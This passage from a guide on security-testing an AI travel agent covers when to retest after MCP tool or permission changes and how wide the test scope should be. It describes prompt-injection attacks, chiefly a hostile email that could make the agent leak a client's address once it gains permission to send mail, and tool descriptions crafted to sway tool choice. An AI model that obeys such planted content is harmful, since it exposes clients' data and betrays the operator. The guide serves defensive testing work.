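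The hash also changes when somebody corrects a spelling mistake, so a person should read the change before ordering a retest. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) classifies the changes in 515 MCP servers, and its categories can help the tester decide how much to repeat. If a developer has reworded a description, the tester can rerun the attacks that try to influence which tool the model chooses. If an input has changed from optional to required, she should check what the agent now puts in it. A new or replaced tool needs its own row in the table and fresh answers to all four questions.

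The firm's own changes matter just as much. Suppose the agent could only read mail during the test, and the firm later lets it send mail. A hostile email that did no damage before might now make the agent leak a client's address, even though the attack and the mail server are the same. A new permission should trigger a retest of every path that leads to it. A new model or a rewritten system prompt should also trigger a retest, as should a repair, which can change how the agent behaves elsewhere.

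Some changes will escape all these checks, so the firm also needs to retest on a regular schedule. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a registry for 89 days and found that rechecking the servers that had changed most often in the past missed too many of the descriptions that needed checking. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and periodically checking the whole list. The study didn't observe live tools, so it doesn't show how often to retest them. The travel firm could run a short automated set of attacks every month and a full test every year, but those intervals are a judgement rather than a research result.

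### Wide or narrow

The firm's finance director might object that eleven rows are too many for ten days. A tester who spends an hour on everything may miss flaws that take patience to find, such as a chain of three small mistakes in `book_trip`. The ClawHub figures partly support this objection, because dependency alerts revealed far fewer real flaws than alerts about authors' own code.

That result supports concentrating on the parts most likely to contain a flaw an attacker can reach, but it concerns only downloaded skills, so it is no reason to concentrate on the parts the operator wrote. A scope limited to the operator's own work would cover `book_trip` but omit the skill, even though a stranger wrote it and it can run under the same account.

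Limiting the scope to parts the firm owns has a practical advantage, because the firm can repair everything the tester finds. It may have to wait months for the author to fix a flaw in somebody else's component. But the firm can sometimes stop an attack that began in such a component without the author's help, by removing the skill, taking away the shell or making `book_trip` reject unknown payees.

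A wide scope also takes less time to test than you might expect from the number of rows. One hostile email sent through the stand-in server tests the system prompt, the orchestration code and the shell permission together, and a second request a day later tests the memory. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a project. People still have to check the results, write good attacks and read the skill, so most of the ten days should go to those tasks.

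Vetting may become a formality. A firm that promises to monitor 80 packages and never reads the warnings would do better to admit that it has excluded them, because then a named person has to accept the risk. People can also disagree about the answers to the four questions, especially about which inputs an attacker controls. No experiment seems to have compared a scope drawn up this way with one based on ownership, so the firm can't know how many more flaws it will find.

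If the budget shrinks to three days, the tester should start with the script that stands in for a deceived model, because the controls it tests limit the damage from a failure in almost every other row. She could spend the second day on hostile emails with the real model and the third on the itinerary skill. The firm should then move the rows she couldn't reach to the list of exclusions, so that nobody later assumes they passed.
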